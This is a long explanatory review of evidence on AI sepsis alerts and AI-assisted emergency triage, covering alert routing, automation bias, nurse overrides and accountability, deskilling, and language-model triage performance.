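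TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. All of these patients were flagged, so the study compared quick with slow responses and cannot show what would have happened without TREWS. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026), a letter on sepsis alerts, adds that clinicians may confirm alerts sooner in patients who already look easier to treat.

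COMPOSER, a neural network developed at the University of California San Diego, went live in two of the university's emergency departments in December 2022. Its designers tried to limit false alarms by having it label a patient "indeterminate" when the patient's data were unlike any in its training records. The alert went to the nurse, who decided whether to tell the physician.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before the model's launch with 1,152 after it. Nurses received 235 alerts a month, so each nurse saw one about every 18 days. They closed only 5.9% of alerts without a response, and in about 55% of cases they replied that they would notify the physician immediately.

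Mortality after the launch was 9.5%. A statistical model that adjusted for season and other factors predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives over five months. But actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of that difference depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

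The changes in treatment also seem too small to explain 22 extra survivors. The share of patients who received antibiotics on time was 84.6%, against an expected 82.8%, a difference of at most about 21 people. Patients with very low blood pressure more often received enough fluid within three hours (59.3% against an expected 53.9%), and the alert may have made staff more watchful in general. The alert may also have led staff to test and treat milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. The departments recorded 7.2 patients with sepsis per day before the launch and 7.9 per day after it, although the two groups had similar severity scores. COMPOSER may well have saved some lives, but probably fewer than 22.

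### Emergency evidence from 2025 and 2026

Epic's second model, released in 2022, is more accurate than its first, but its performance still differs widely between hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 emergency and inpatient visits. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With the same 60% target, the model would flag about 38 of every 200 patients at Michigan and 10 at MetroHealth. A hospital that copies another's threshold could overwhelm its staff with alerts or miss most of its cases.

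The model also helps little at triage. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. These patients already met the criteria for sepsis when a triage nurse would most need the warning. Among the remaining cases it caught, the model typically reached the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (which checks for poor oxygen supply to the tissues). At one site, it gave no advance warning for at least a quarter of those patients.

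The most rigorous recent trial of outcomes found no benefit. In *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025), four children's emergency departments began using a machine learning alert at randomly assigned times. It warned staff about children who were likely to go into septic shock, when blood pressure falls dangerously low. Among 1,331 visits with suspected sepsis, staff gave antibiotics and fluid within an hour of suspecting it in 39.0% of visits with the alert and 38.9% without it. Antibiotic timing did not differ either. The confidence intervals are wide, and the main measure would miss any benefit from suspecting sepsis earlier, because it counts time only from suspicion. But earlier suspicion should still have lowered the rate of shock, which did not differ with the alert.

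The alerts in this trial did not change treatment, even though they were rare, staff called them valuable and unobtrusive, and all four departments still used them six months later.

Other results are more encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial at a Thai hospital in which 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine learning alert, compared with 60.1% without it. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter with the alert (46 minutes versus 50). Kshatri cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which mortality was 19% lower with sepsis alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Many hospitals introduced training or new treatment protocols along with the alert, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the software.

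In San Diego, the developers added a language model that reads patients' notes when COMPOSER is uncertain. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports that the share of alerts answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%, with no significant change in antibiotic timing. However, alerts rose from about 127 to 247 a month. Unless alerts were counted differently in the two periods, staff rejected about 50 a month, up from about 35.

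### Results from wards

Some of the best-known studies were done only on hospital wards. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of 60,000 adults on 45 Saudi wards in which a simple sepsis score triggered alerts to the nurse and the physician. Critical Care Reviews cautions that even a worthwhile fall in deaths has to be weighed against false positives and antibiotic complications. Xi notes that the rapid response team was also called out more often in the ward study of automatic alerts mentioned in the previous section.

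These results may not carry over to emergency departments. On a ward at night, a patient can deteriorate for hours between checks, so an alert may be the first sign of trouble. In the treatment area of an emergency department, a nurse and a physician are usually already investigating the patient. Patients in a crowded waiting room are more like those on the ward, as long as someone keeps measuring their vital signs.

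Ward staff do not necessarily welcome the alerts either. Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* often gave sepsis alerts as an example of an unhelpful interruption and rarely learned anything new from the alerts.

NIHR's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a summary from England's public health research funder, reports a 14% relative fall in deaths and a 35% higher chance of antibiotics within an hour. It covers whole acute hospitals, so the effect in their emergency departments alone is unclear.

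### Who should receive the alert?

| Route | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up to the physician | The physician can order treatment at once | It may appear late or in the middle of another order |
| Message to the nurse | The nurse opens the chart often and can check the patient | The nurse has to find the physician |
| Icon on the tracking board | It interrupts nobody and the whole team can see it | Staff can easily miss it |
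| Remote team that screens alerts | Fewer false alarms reach the department | It needs extra staff and adds a delay |

A pop-up usually appears only when someone opens the patient's chart. An emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time, so a warning can go unseen for a while. Boussina and colleagues sent COMPOSER's alerts to nurses for this reason. At the reported rate of 55%, nurses would have passed on about 130 of the 235 alerts each month to physicians. This filtering helps only if the nurses were right to hold back the rest, which the study did not check. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* found that many of the trainee physicians surveyed considered their hospital's existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

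A warning can appear on the tracking board without a pop-up. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), a guide for emergency nurses, describes an alert that turns the patient's room cell red and labels it as possible sepsis or septic shock. The nurse can hover over the cell for details and clear the alert when finished. The alert requires at least two of the four older criteria and a sign of organ damage. The tracking board suits a warning that can wait ten minutes, but a busy nurse may not look at it in that time.

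With a remote team, a nurse or pharmacist reads the chart first and phones the department only if the alert seems right. In the 200-visit example, a reviewer who took five minutes per chart would spend just under two hours a day on the work. If the reviewer filtered out three-quarters of the false alarms and none of the correct ones, the department would get eight calls instead of 23 alerts, and 40% of the calls would be right. Real departments can see similar numbers of alerts. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that during a six-month pilot in Duke University Hospital's emergency department, software called Sepsis Watch found an average of 14 patients a day who met sepsis criteria and seven at high risk.

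*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* also describes the best evidence for involving someone outside the treating team, a randomized study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. A warning flag in the EMR, together with an automatic notice to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days versus 22.5). The pharmacist was an extra recipient and did not screen the alerts first, so the study is better evidence for adding someone who can speed up treatment than for filtering alerts.

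The evidence for a dedicated sepsis team is weaker. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* found 29% lower odds of death after a hospital introduced an emergency department alert and then a response team. But staff also began identifying patients with less severe illness, who were less likely to die anyway, and the analysis may not have fully adjusted for this.

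The SEPTIC trial could settle part of the question. It randomly assigned emergency patients to an alert for the nurse, an alert for the prescriber, both or neither. Veeva's *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* lists 25,668 participants. No results seem to have appeared yet.

Another option is to interrupt staff only when treatment is falling behind. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* tested pages sent when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of not receiving the recommended care within three hours. Staff followed the guidelines more often, but they frequently stopped the antibiotics early, and many patients' cultures grew nothing. This suggests that some of the people treated faster probably did not need the treatment.

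Feedback after the visit avoids interruption. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians either to receive an AI review of their sepsis care when the patient was discharged or to receive none. Physicians with feedback met the US quality standard for 82.9% of patients, compared with 70.1% for the others. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. Most of the improvement came from the fluid requirement, which depends heavily on documentation, so the physicians may have improved their notes more than their care.

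### When should an alert interrupt?

An interruption is easiest to justify when waiting for the next natural pause would harm the patient. For sepsis, this depends on how likely the diagnosis is. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* found that the timing of antibiotics made no difference for patients with possible sepsis. Among those with probable sepsis who were likely to go into shock, 14.2% died when given antibiotics within an hour of triage, compared with 19.1% when given them between one and three hours after triage. Data from a second hospital system, which had far fewer patients, did not confirm this difference. Probable sepsis may therefore justify an interrupting alert, while possible sepsis can go on the tracking board.

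The alert should also give the recipient new information. If the physicians in the 200-visit example already suspect sepsis in half of the correctly flagged patients, only 1.6 of the 23 daily alerts are useful. At two minutes per alert, staff spend about 28 minutes for each useful warning. That time is well spent if the warning brings forward treatment for a patient about to go into shock, but not if the physician still has to wait for the same blood results.

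An alert is worth the interruption only if the recipient can act on it at once. Kshatri recommends that, before an alert goes live, a hospital name the recipient, the expected response and the next person to contact, and decide what alert burden would lead it to pause the tool. The hospital also has to know how often the alert is right for its own patients, and it should have reason to think that a less intrusive display would not work.

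The table applies these conditions to COMPOSER, the alert with the best reported results in emergency departments, and to Epic's first sepsis model. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had used Epic's first model for live alerts and turned those alerts off when they adopted the second version.

| Condition | COMPOSER | Epic's first model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay would harm the patient | Likely for probable sepsis | Likely for probable sepsis |
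| The warning is new to staff | Often, though some nurses replied that treatment was under way | Doubtful, since antibiotics were an input |
| The recipient can act | Nurse checks the patient and notifies the physician | Depends on the route |
| Right often enough, with a bearable workload | 25–30% of replies were "no infection suspected"; 1.65 alerts per nurse a month | 7–14% of flagged patients had sepsis, at 60% sensitivity |
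| A quieter display would not work | Not tested | Not tested |

COMPOSER meets most of the conditions, but nobody has shown that its message had to interrupt the nurse. An icon on the tracking board might have worked as well.

Epic's first model fails on accuracy and probably on novelty, so the four health systems had good reason to replace it. Yet the pharmacist trial used the same Epic score to flag patients, and they received antibiotics 42 minutes sooner. A poor model can apparently still help if its alert reaches someone who will get the drug to the patient. The second model's alerts also need to reach someone who will act on them, since at least 74% of the patients it flagged at each of the four systems did not have sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first model.

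## What happens when staff and the tool disagree?

Even when an alert or recommended triage level reaches the right nurse in time, it may be wrong, or the nurse may mistakenly dismiss it. Whether a tool makes patients safer therefore depends partly on how well staff tell good advice from bad.

### Four cases

| | Nurse follows the tool | Nurse overrides the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Correct level | Good advice lost |
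| Tool is wrong | Error reaches the patient | Nurse catches the error |

Staff can over-rely on the tool by following wrong advice, or under-rely on it by overriding correct advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of how people use AI has to measure both. A nurse who rejected every recommendation would catch all of the tool's errors but lose all of its good advice.

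Staff can also rely too much on the tool when it gives no advice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* separates commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the software gave no warning. A nurse who doesn't recheck a patient in the waiting room because no alert has appeared may be making an omission error.

A tool's average accuracy doesn't show how often either fault occurs. In an invented example, nurses working alone choose the right triage level for 870 of 1,000 patients, and the hospital tries two tools. The example assumes that a nurse who overrides wrong advice chooses the right level.

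| Patients out of 1,000 | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 800 | 900 |
| Nurses follow right advice | 760 | 855 |
| Nurses override right advice | 40 | 45 |
| Nurses override wrong advice | 120 | 10 |
| Nurses follow wrong advice | 80 | 90 |
| Final level is right | 880 | 865 |

Tool B is more accurate than Tool A, but nurses do worse with it than with Tool A or no tool. They catch 60% of Tool A's errors and only 10% of Tool B's, perhaps because they see little reason to check a tool that is seldom wrong. They would have to catch 25 of Tool B's 100 errors to do as well as they do with Tool A. A hospital that tracked only how often nurses follow the tool would prefer Tool B, because they follow it for 94.5% of patients, compared with 84% for Tool A.

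The kind of error matters as well. The 90 uncaught errors do little harm if they place patients with sore throats at level 4 instead of 5, but some patients may die if the errors place patients with heart attacks at level 3.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 US hospital clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician chose treatments for three patients without AI, then for six with AI that estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. For half of the clinicians, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message saying that it deferred to them.

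The table covers only the conditions that the researchers had marked for withholding, about 89% of which the software had got wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Withholding those predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. They had all ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction meant nothing about the patient, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. A triage nurse might likewise take "no recommendation" as reassurance, so hiding low-confidence advice, as suggested earlier for the Swedish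 dispatch marks, calls for caution.

Training and experience seemed to matter, although the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably. Among clinicians who saw wrong predictions, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points for physicians.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment in which experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which built their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

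Less experienced staff may also gain the most from good advice, so withholding the tool from them isn't an obvious solution. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* makes this point about collapsed lungs on X-rays, but also reports that emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases.

The effort needed to override the tool also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. This supports the earlier advice not to make every override harder than agreement.

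None of these experiments tested triage nurses at work. One pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited mostly nurses (59 of 68 participants), but it used primary care cases that went beyond a nurse's usual role.

### Experiments in which staff rejected good advice

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 surgical, emergency and critical care staff 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. Participants had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For each case, they listened to a report lasting about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to answer. In half the cases, recommendations appeared when the report ended. Each participant was due to receive nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones.

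After a wrong recommendation, 34 of 71 final answers were wrong. In 26 of those 34, the participant had already chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared, and only two answers changed from right to wrong, so the error count overstates automation bias. A hospital will likewise overstate over-reliance if it counts every match between a nurse's triage level and a wrong recommendation without knowing which level the nurse had in mind beforehand.

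Under-reliance was more common. Participants switched in only 15 of the 66 decisions where they had already chosen the wrong answer when a correct recommendation appeared. In another third of all decisions with recommendations, the participant had moved on before the advice appeared, which can easily happen when staff are short of time.

Participants still made better decisions with the recommendations and an on-screen summary of the child's condition than with no AI (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Their accuracy did not clearly depend on whether the recommendation was right, so part of the benefit may have come from the summary. But the summary alone did not significantly improve decisions.

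Intensive care physicians in London sometimes rejected safe advice even without time pressure. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 of them to prescribe fluids and a blood pressure drug for six simulated patients with sepsis. The AI's advice was safe for four patients and unsafe for two. The physicians said they would stop the AI's doses from being given automatically for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

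Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, which is encouraging, but the rate would probably be lower in everyday use because the unsafe doses were extreme and therefore easy to spot. The 29% of safe recommendations they stopped would matter more in practice, where most advice is presumably safe. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians acting at the same rates would stop about 8 of them, along with 287 safe ones. Some refusals of safe recommendations might be reasonable, since experts disagree about the best doses in sepsis.

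In one study, physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites another study in which explanations made people accept advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Hospitals therefore shouldn't rely on explanations as their main protection against bad advice.

### Mount Sinai: does the nurse's opinion add anything?

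Some hospitals may conclude from such results that the software should decide alone, and the Mount Sinai study mentioned earlier seems to support that conclusion. In that study, *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), 574 triage nurses recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted. The researchers compared the nurses' answers for 46,912 visits with a model's predictions.

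| | Nurses | Model, 30% threshold | Model, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% | 86.7% |
| Admitted patients identified | 64.8% | 70.8% | 45.3% |
| Predicted admissions that were correct | 52.2% | 60.6% | 77.1% |

At the 30% threshold, the model beat the nurses on all three measures. It correctly predicted about 540 more admissions and made about 1,200 fewer incorrect predictions of admission. When the researchers added the nurse's answer as a vote alongside the model's prediction at the 50% threshold, accuracy was 86.2%, slightly lower than the 86.7% for the model alone.

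Accuracy is a poor measure here, because only 19% of the patients were admitted. Predicting that everyone would go home would have been right 80.6% of the time, almost as often as the nurses. At its most accurate threshold, the model missed more than half of the admissions.

The model also relied on the nurses, since its inputs included their triage notes and the acuity levels they assigned. The acuity level was one of its three strongest predictors. The study therefore found that a further opinion from the nurse added nothing to a model that already used the nurse's triage assessment. The vote also did not account for how confident the nurse was. Nover and colleagues cite earlier research in which nurses who felt confident about an admission outperformed an objective score.

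The study does not settle who should decide acuity, because needing admission is different from needing urgent care. A patient with a broken hip will need a bed but can often wait for a doctor, while one with a severe allergic reaction needs immediate treatment but may go home the same day. In the health system's records, 35% of level-1 patients did not count as admitted. Replacing the nurse's triage decision would also remove one of the model's best inputs. The researchers did not test the model in live use, so the study cannot show what nurses would do when they disagreed with its prediction.

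### What nurses in Shanghai say

Jiang and colleagues surveyed 162 triage nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments between June and August 2025. All had used the same AI triage system for at least three months. The system recommends a triage level, and the nurse makes the final decision.

The survey measured psychological safety, meaning whether nurses felt able to use, question or override the AI, or report a problem with it, without fear of blame. Nurses who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety had a better attitude to the system, by 0.40 standard deviations on average. The corresponding figures were 0.48 for how well the system fitted their work and 0.39 for how understandable its reasons were. Nurses with a better attitude also intended more strongly to keep using the system (0.63).

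Perceived risk covered worries about clinical error, unclear law and personal blame. These worries seemed to weaken the link between liking the system and intending to use it, but the effect was small and its confidence interval included zero.

All of these answers came from one questionnaire, so a nurse in a good mood may have given high marks throughout. The survey also measured stated intention, which can differ greatly from use. Physicians rated PE Dx highly, for example, but seldom opened it. Intention is even less informative when advice appears automatically, because a nurse who intends to use the system might accept everything it recommends or overrule half of it. The studies of the Yale nurses and the Swedish dispatchers are more informative about disagreement because they recorded what staff chose.

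The 18 Shanghai nurses interviewed by Mao and colleagues were unsure who was in charge, and one asked whether the nurse or the AI should take the lead. Nurses who had used an AI system could change the triage level it assigned, but they had no clear rule on how far they could go. Mao and colleagues suggest that junior nurses may follow the AI because they lack experience, while senior nurses hesitate to correct it because they fear a dispute afterwards. If so, senior nurses' experience may not help a department catch errors unless they know the hospital will support them.

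### Who answers for an override or a followed error?

Another Shanghai nurse asked who would be responsible if following the system's prompts delayed a patient's treatment. Overriding the tool and following it leave different records when the decision is wrong. If a nurse overrides the tool's level 2 rating and the patient collapses, the record shows that the nurse rejected a warning. If the nurse follows a level 3 rating that is wrong, the record shows agreement, and the nurse can cite the tool's advice in defence. A nurse who worries about blame therefore has a reason to follow advice that seems wrong.

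Some staff in the trauma experiment told Mastrianni and colleagues they worried that ignoring the AI might bring legal consequences or make their teammates distrust them. One surgical resident expected to be more afraid to go against it in a real emergency, despite having no idea how accurate it was.

Reviewing only overrides would make this worse. In the Tool B example, such a review would cover 55 patients, including 10 whom nurses protected from an error, and miss all 90 for whom nurses followed bad advice. A fairer review would sample both groups and judge each decision on what the nurse could have known at the time.

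Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals spell out when nurses should accept, question or override a recommendation. They also suggest testing a "safe harbour" that protects nurses who follow hospital rules in good faith when the AI turns out to be wrong. This protection should also cover good-faith overrides, or it will give nurses one more reason to agree with the AI. The survey did not test any of these measures.

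### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects the patient being triaged. Nurses who read the tool's recommended level first also get less practice at weighing vague complaints, and new nurses may never learn to do it well. This loss of skill takes longer to develop and would extend to patients whom nurses assess without the tool, for example during an outage.

There is little direct evidence from emergency care that using AI weakens clinicians' own skills. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, warns that trainees may stop forming their own list of possible diagnoses, but it bases much of the warning on opinion articles and surveys. This lack of evidence is not very reassuring, since few hospitals have used AI triage long enough to notice a decline.

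A hospital can check whether nurses' own judgement is declining by asking for their triage level before showing the tool's advice, as recommended earlier. Suppose nurses recognise 79% of critically ill patients before seeing the advice in the tool's first year and 74% in its third, while the share they recognise after seeing it stays at 83%. A hospital that tracked only final choices would miss the decline until the tool failed. First choices are an imperfect measure because nurses who know that advice is coming may take less care over them.

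Practice may help with both problems. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, recommends that clinicians assess the patient themselves before consulting the AI, practice with deliberately wrong AI advice, and pause when the AI's advice conflicts with what they see at the bedside.

### Danger that never reaches the record

Some patients look or act seriously ill while their recorded data seem normal, as when the woman with chest discomfort is grey and sweating. How a patient sounds can also be a warning. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* describes Swedish primary care nurses who moved to triage by text message and lost what they called the "clinical ear", the ability to hear urgency in a caller's breathing or hesitation.

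The patient's choice of words can cause the same problem. In *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) worries that software that relies on a recognisable complaint may rank a woman who says only that she feels "just off" below someone who describes the same illness in textbook terms.

Developers could add a box for "looks seriously unwell" and train the model on it. That would give the model some of what the nurse sees, but also any bias in how nurses see different patients. It would take a few extra seconds per patient, and the model couldn't learn it from past records, which don't have the box.

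### Who should have the last word?

These patients are the main reason to let nurses overrule the tool. The nurse has information that the tool lacks and is accountable for the decision. Holding nurses responsible for a triage level they could not change would be unfair and probably unsafe. The Yale nurses who agreed with the AI most often generally did better than the AI alone, so some overrides are clearly right.

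The case for stronger defaults starts with the errors nurses make without AI. Basu points out that in the Kaiser Permanente audit from the first section, nurses undertriaged Black patients about 19% more often than White patients, and patients who had recently been in intensive care 37% more often than others. A recent intensive care stay is in the patient's record, where software can find it in a fraction of a second but a busy nurse may not look. If nurses dismiss correct warnings as often as the trauma staff did, advice they can ignore with one click will not help many of these patients.

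A department can make the tool's recommendation harder to override in one direction only. The nurse could still raise any patient's urgency freely, but if the tool recommended level 1 or 2 and the nurse preferred a less urgent level, the patient would keep the tool's level until a second nurse had checked. In a department with 240 arrivals a day, if this happened for 5% of patients and each check took two minutes, the checks would take 24 minutes a day.

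The London simulation gives some support for a second opinion. Physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations themselves, or 92% counting those they referred to a colleague. But colleagues can make things worse. When a researcher playing the bedside nurse tried to talk each physician out of one decision about unsafe advice, two junior physicians changed their minds and accepted the advice. The second nurse should therefore see the patient before hearing what the first nurse or the tool recommends.

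A hospital should introduce such a default only after its own records show that the tool is usually right when it recommends a more urgent level than the nurse. If most of those patients turn out to be well, the rule will fill monitored beds with people who could have waited. With or without the default, nurses should be able to overrule the tool when it recommends a less urgent level than they do. If the tool recommends level 3 but the nurse thinks the woman looks grey, the woman should go in at level 2.

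## What do language models and automatic note-taking add or disturb?

A risk model with fixed inputs cannot use the fact that the woman with chest discomfort looks grey. But if a nurse types this into the triage note, a language model can read it. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs trained on huge amounts of text to read and write. They can use more of what patients and nurses say than a risk model can, but their answers often take longer to arrive and to read, can change from one run to the next and sometimes contain invented details.

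### What a language model can do with words

A conventional model may lose its most informative input if software files "tight chest" under the wrong complaint, but a language model can read the nurse's original words. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, also found that language models were more robust than conventional machine learning to missing data and to patients unlike those in the training records.

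Language models can also summarise long charts, which triage nurses rarely have time to read. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the EMR of a European university hospital that answers questions about a patient's record. Summaries, searches and note drafting made up more than 70% of its use in a one-month pilot. In the five months after the hospital-wide launch, 1,028 staff held 14,910 conversations with it, or about three per person a month. Most staff were therefore not using it for every patient.

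A model can also draft the triage note. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Workflow Efficiency via Speech Recognition and RAG* (Sun, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for Taiwan that transcribes the conversation between nurse and patient and looks up the relevant triage guidelines. The design has no results from patients yet.

Language models find it harder to follow a conversation than to read a finished note. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points in the conversation between nurse and patient and found that what patients said after stating their main complaint did not improve the models' triage. If the woman first mentions "a bit of discomfort" and only later says that it spreads to her jaw, such a model may not raise her triage level.

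Models may also ask patients too few questions. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated two versions of a triage tool that communicates with patients. Both versions received their lowest rating for whether they had asked enough questions.

A language model can explain its answer in sentences, which are easier to read than a chart of Shapley values, but the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact*, warn that a written explanation can seem persuasive even when the model had incomplete information.

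### How often do models agree with triage staff?

The largest comparison comes from Thessaloniki, Greece. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 patients whom emergency physicians had already triaged with the ESI. The models received each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs.

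The team measured agreement with weighted kappa:

*κ* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The score weights each error by the square of its size, so placing a patient two levels off counts four times as much as an error of one level. The score is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Model | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 |
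| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 |
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 |
| ChatGPT-5 Instant | 0.176 |

The paper's abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek the same score, but its detailed results give them different scores. The best models matched the physician's level for 61.7% of patients. This is a modest result, because a program that answered "level 3" every time would have matched the nurses for 61.4% of patients in the Californian hospitals described in the first section.

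The team discarded 2.1% of answers from ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 9.6% from DeepSeek as unusable, for example because the model named a clinic that doesn't exist. At those rates, a department with 240 arrivals a day would leave about 5 patients a day without advice if it used ChatGPT-5 Thinking, or about 23 if it used DeepSeek.

Newer versions have replaced all seven models, which date from 2025, so the ranking is out of date and current models may do better. The method probably also lowered the scores. Every model received the same short instructions, with no guideline text or examples, and had to name the right clinic in Greek capital letters. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.87 for referrals to the eye clinic and 0.02 for orthopaedics. A model that can recognise eye problems should also be able to recognise a broken wrist, so the low orthopaedics score seems more likely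 to reflect a mismatch in the clinic's name than poor medical judgement.

A study in Hong Kong shows how much the set-up matters. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 real triage notes, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Here, it supplied up to two sections of the local triage guidelines and a few similar cases from 3,000 other visits to the same hospital.

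| | Model alone | Model with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with expert nurses | 54.2% | 80.2% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.801 | 0.902 |
| Overtriage | 28.8% | 12.7% |
| Undertriage | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The last two rows count only errors that moved a patient between three broad groups: levels 1 and 2, level 3, and levels 4 and 5.

The kappas from Hong Kong and Thessaloniki are not comparable, although the Hong Kong model scored far higher, even without retrieval, than its close relative did in Thessaloniki. The Hong Kong sample included extra patients from the rare triage levels, and a wider spread of levels tends to raise kappa. The Hong Kong expert nurses also worked from the same written information as the model, so they too would have missed that a patient looked grey if nobody had written it down, whereas the Greek physicians had seen their patients.

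Wong and Wong also compared triage levels with what later happened to patients. The system gave an urgent enough level to 124 of the 130 patients who had a serious course, while the nurses who had triaged them did so for 117. The difference of seven patients is encouraging, but it comes from one hospital's past records and doesn't show what nurses would do with the advice. DeepSeek-V3 is an old model by now, and a newer one might need less help from retrieval.

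### Answers that change and answers that run long

A conventional risk model gives the same output for the same inputs. Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same patient can get a different triage level on a second run. Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 written cases 20 times each. On average, the more accurate version of their tool gave a case its most common level in 85% of runs (17 of 20).

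The other version added fixed rules and gave the same level every time. But in a separate test on 10,030 cases, it matched the recorded level less often (42.8% against 57.5%) and undertriaged more than twice as many patients (29.8% against 13.1%). A vendor's claim that its tool is consistent is therefore little evidence that it is safe. The EMR can keep the advice from changing for no reason by saving the first answer and requesting another only when new data arrive.

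The more accurate version also produced longer output, averaging 230 words per case compared with 125. Reading 230 words takes about a minute. In the earlier example of one nurse and 10 arrivals an hour, an extra minute per patient raises the average wait for triage from 8 minutes to 25. The triage form should therefore show only the level and one short reason, with a link to the rest.

### Seconds or minutes?

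The model also takes time to answer. The times below come from different tasks and computers, so they are only a rough guide.

| System | Task | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong system with retrieval | Triage level with reasons | About 1 minute |
| TriageMaster-70B | Likelihood of a heart problem, with reasons | 2.2 minutes on average |
| Three language-model agents | Diagnosis from hospital records | 92 to 100 seconds (medians) |
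| Decision2Care, a decision agent | Diagnosis from hospital records | 2.2 seconds (median) |

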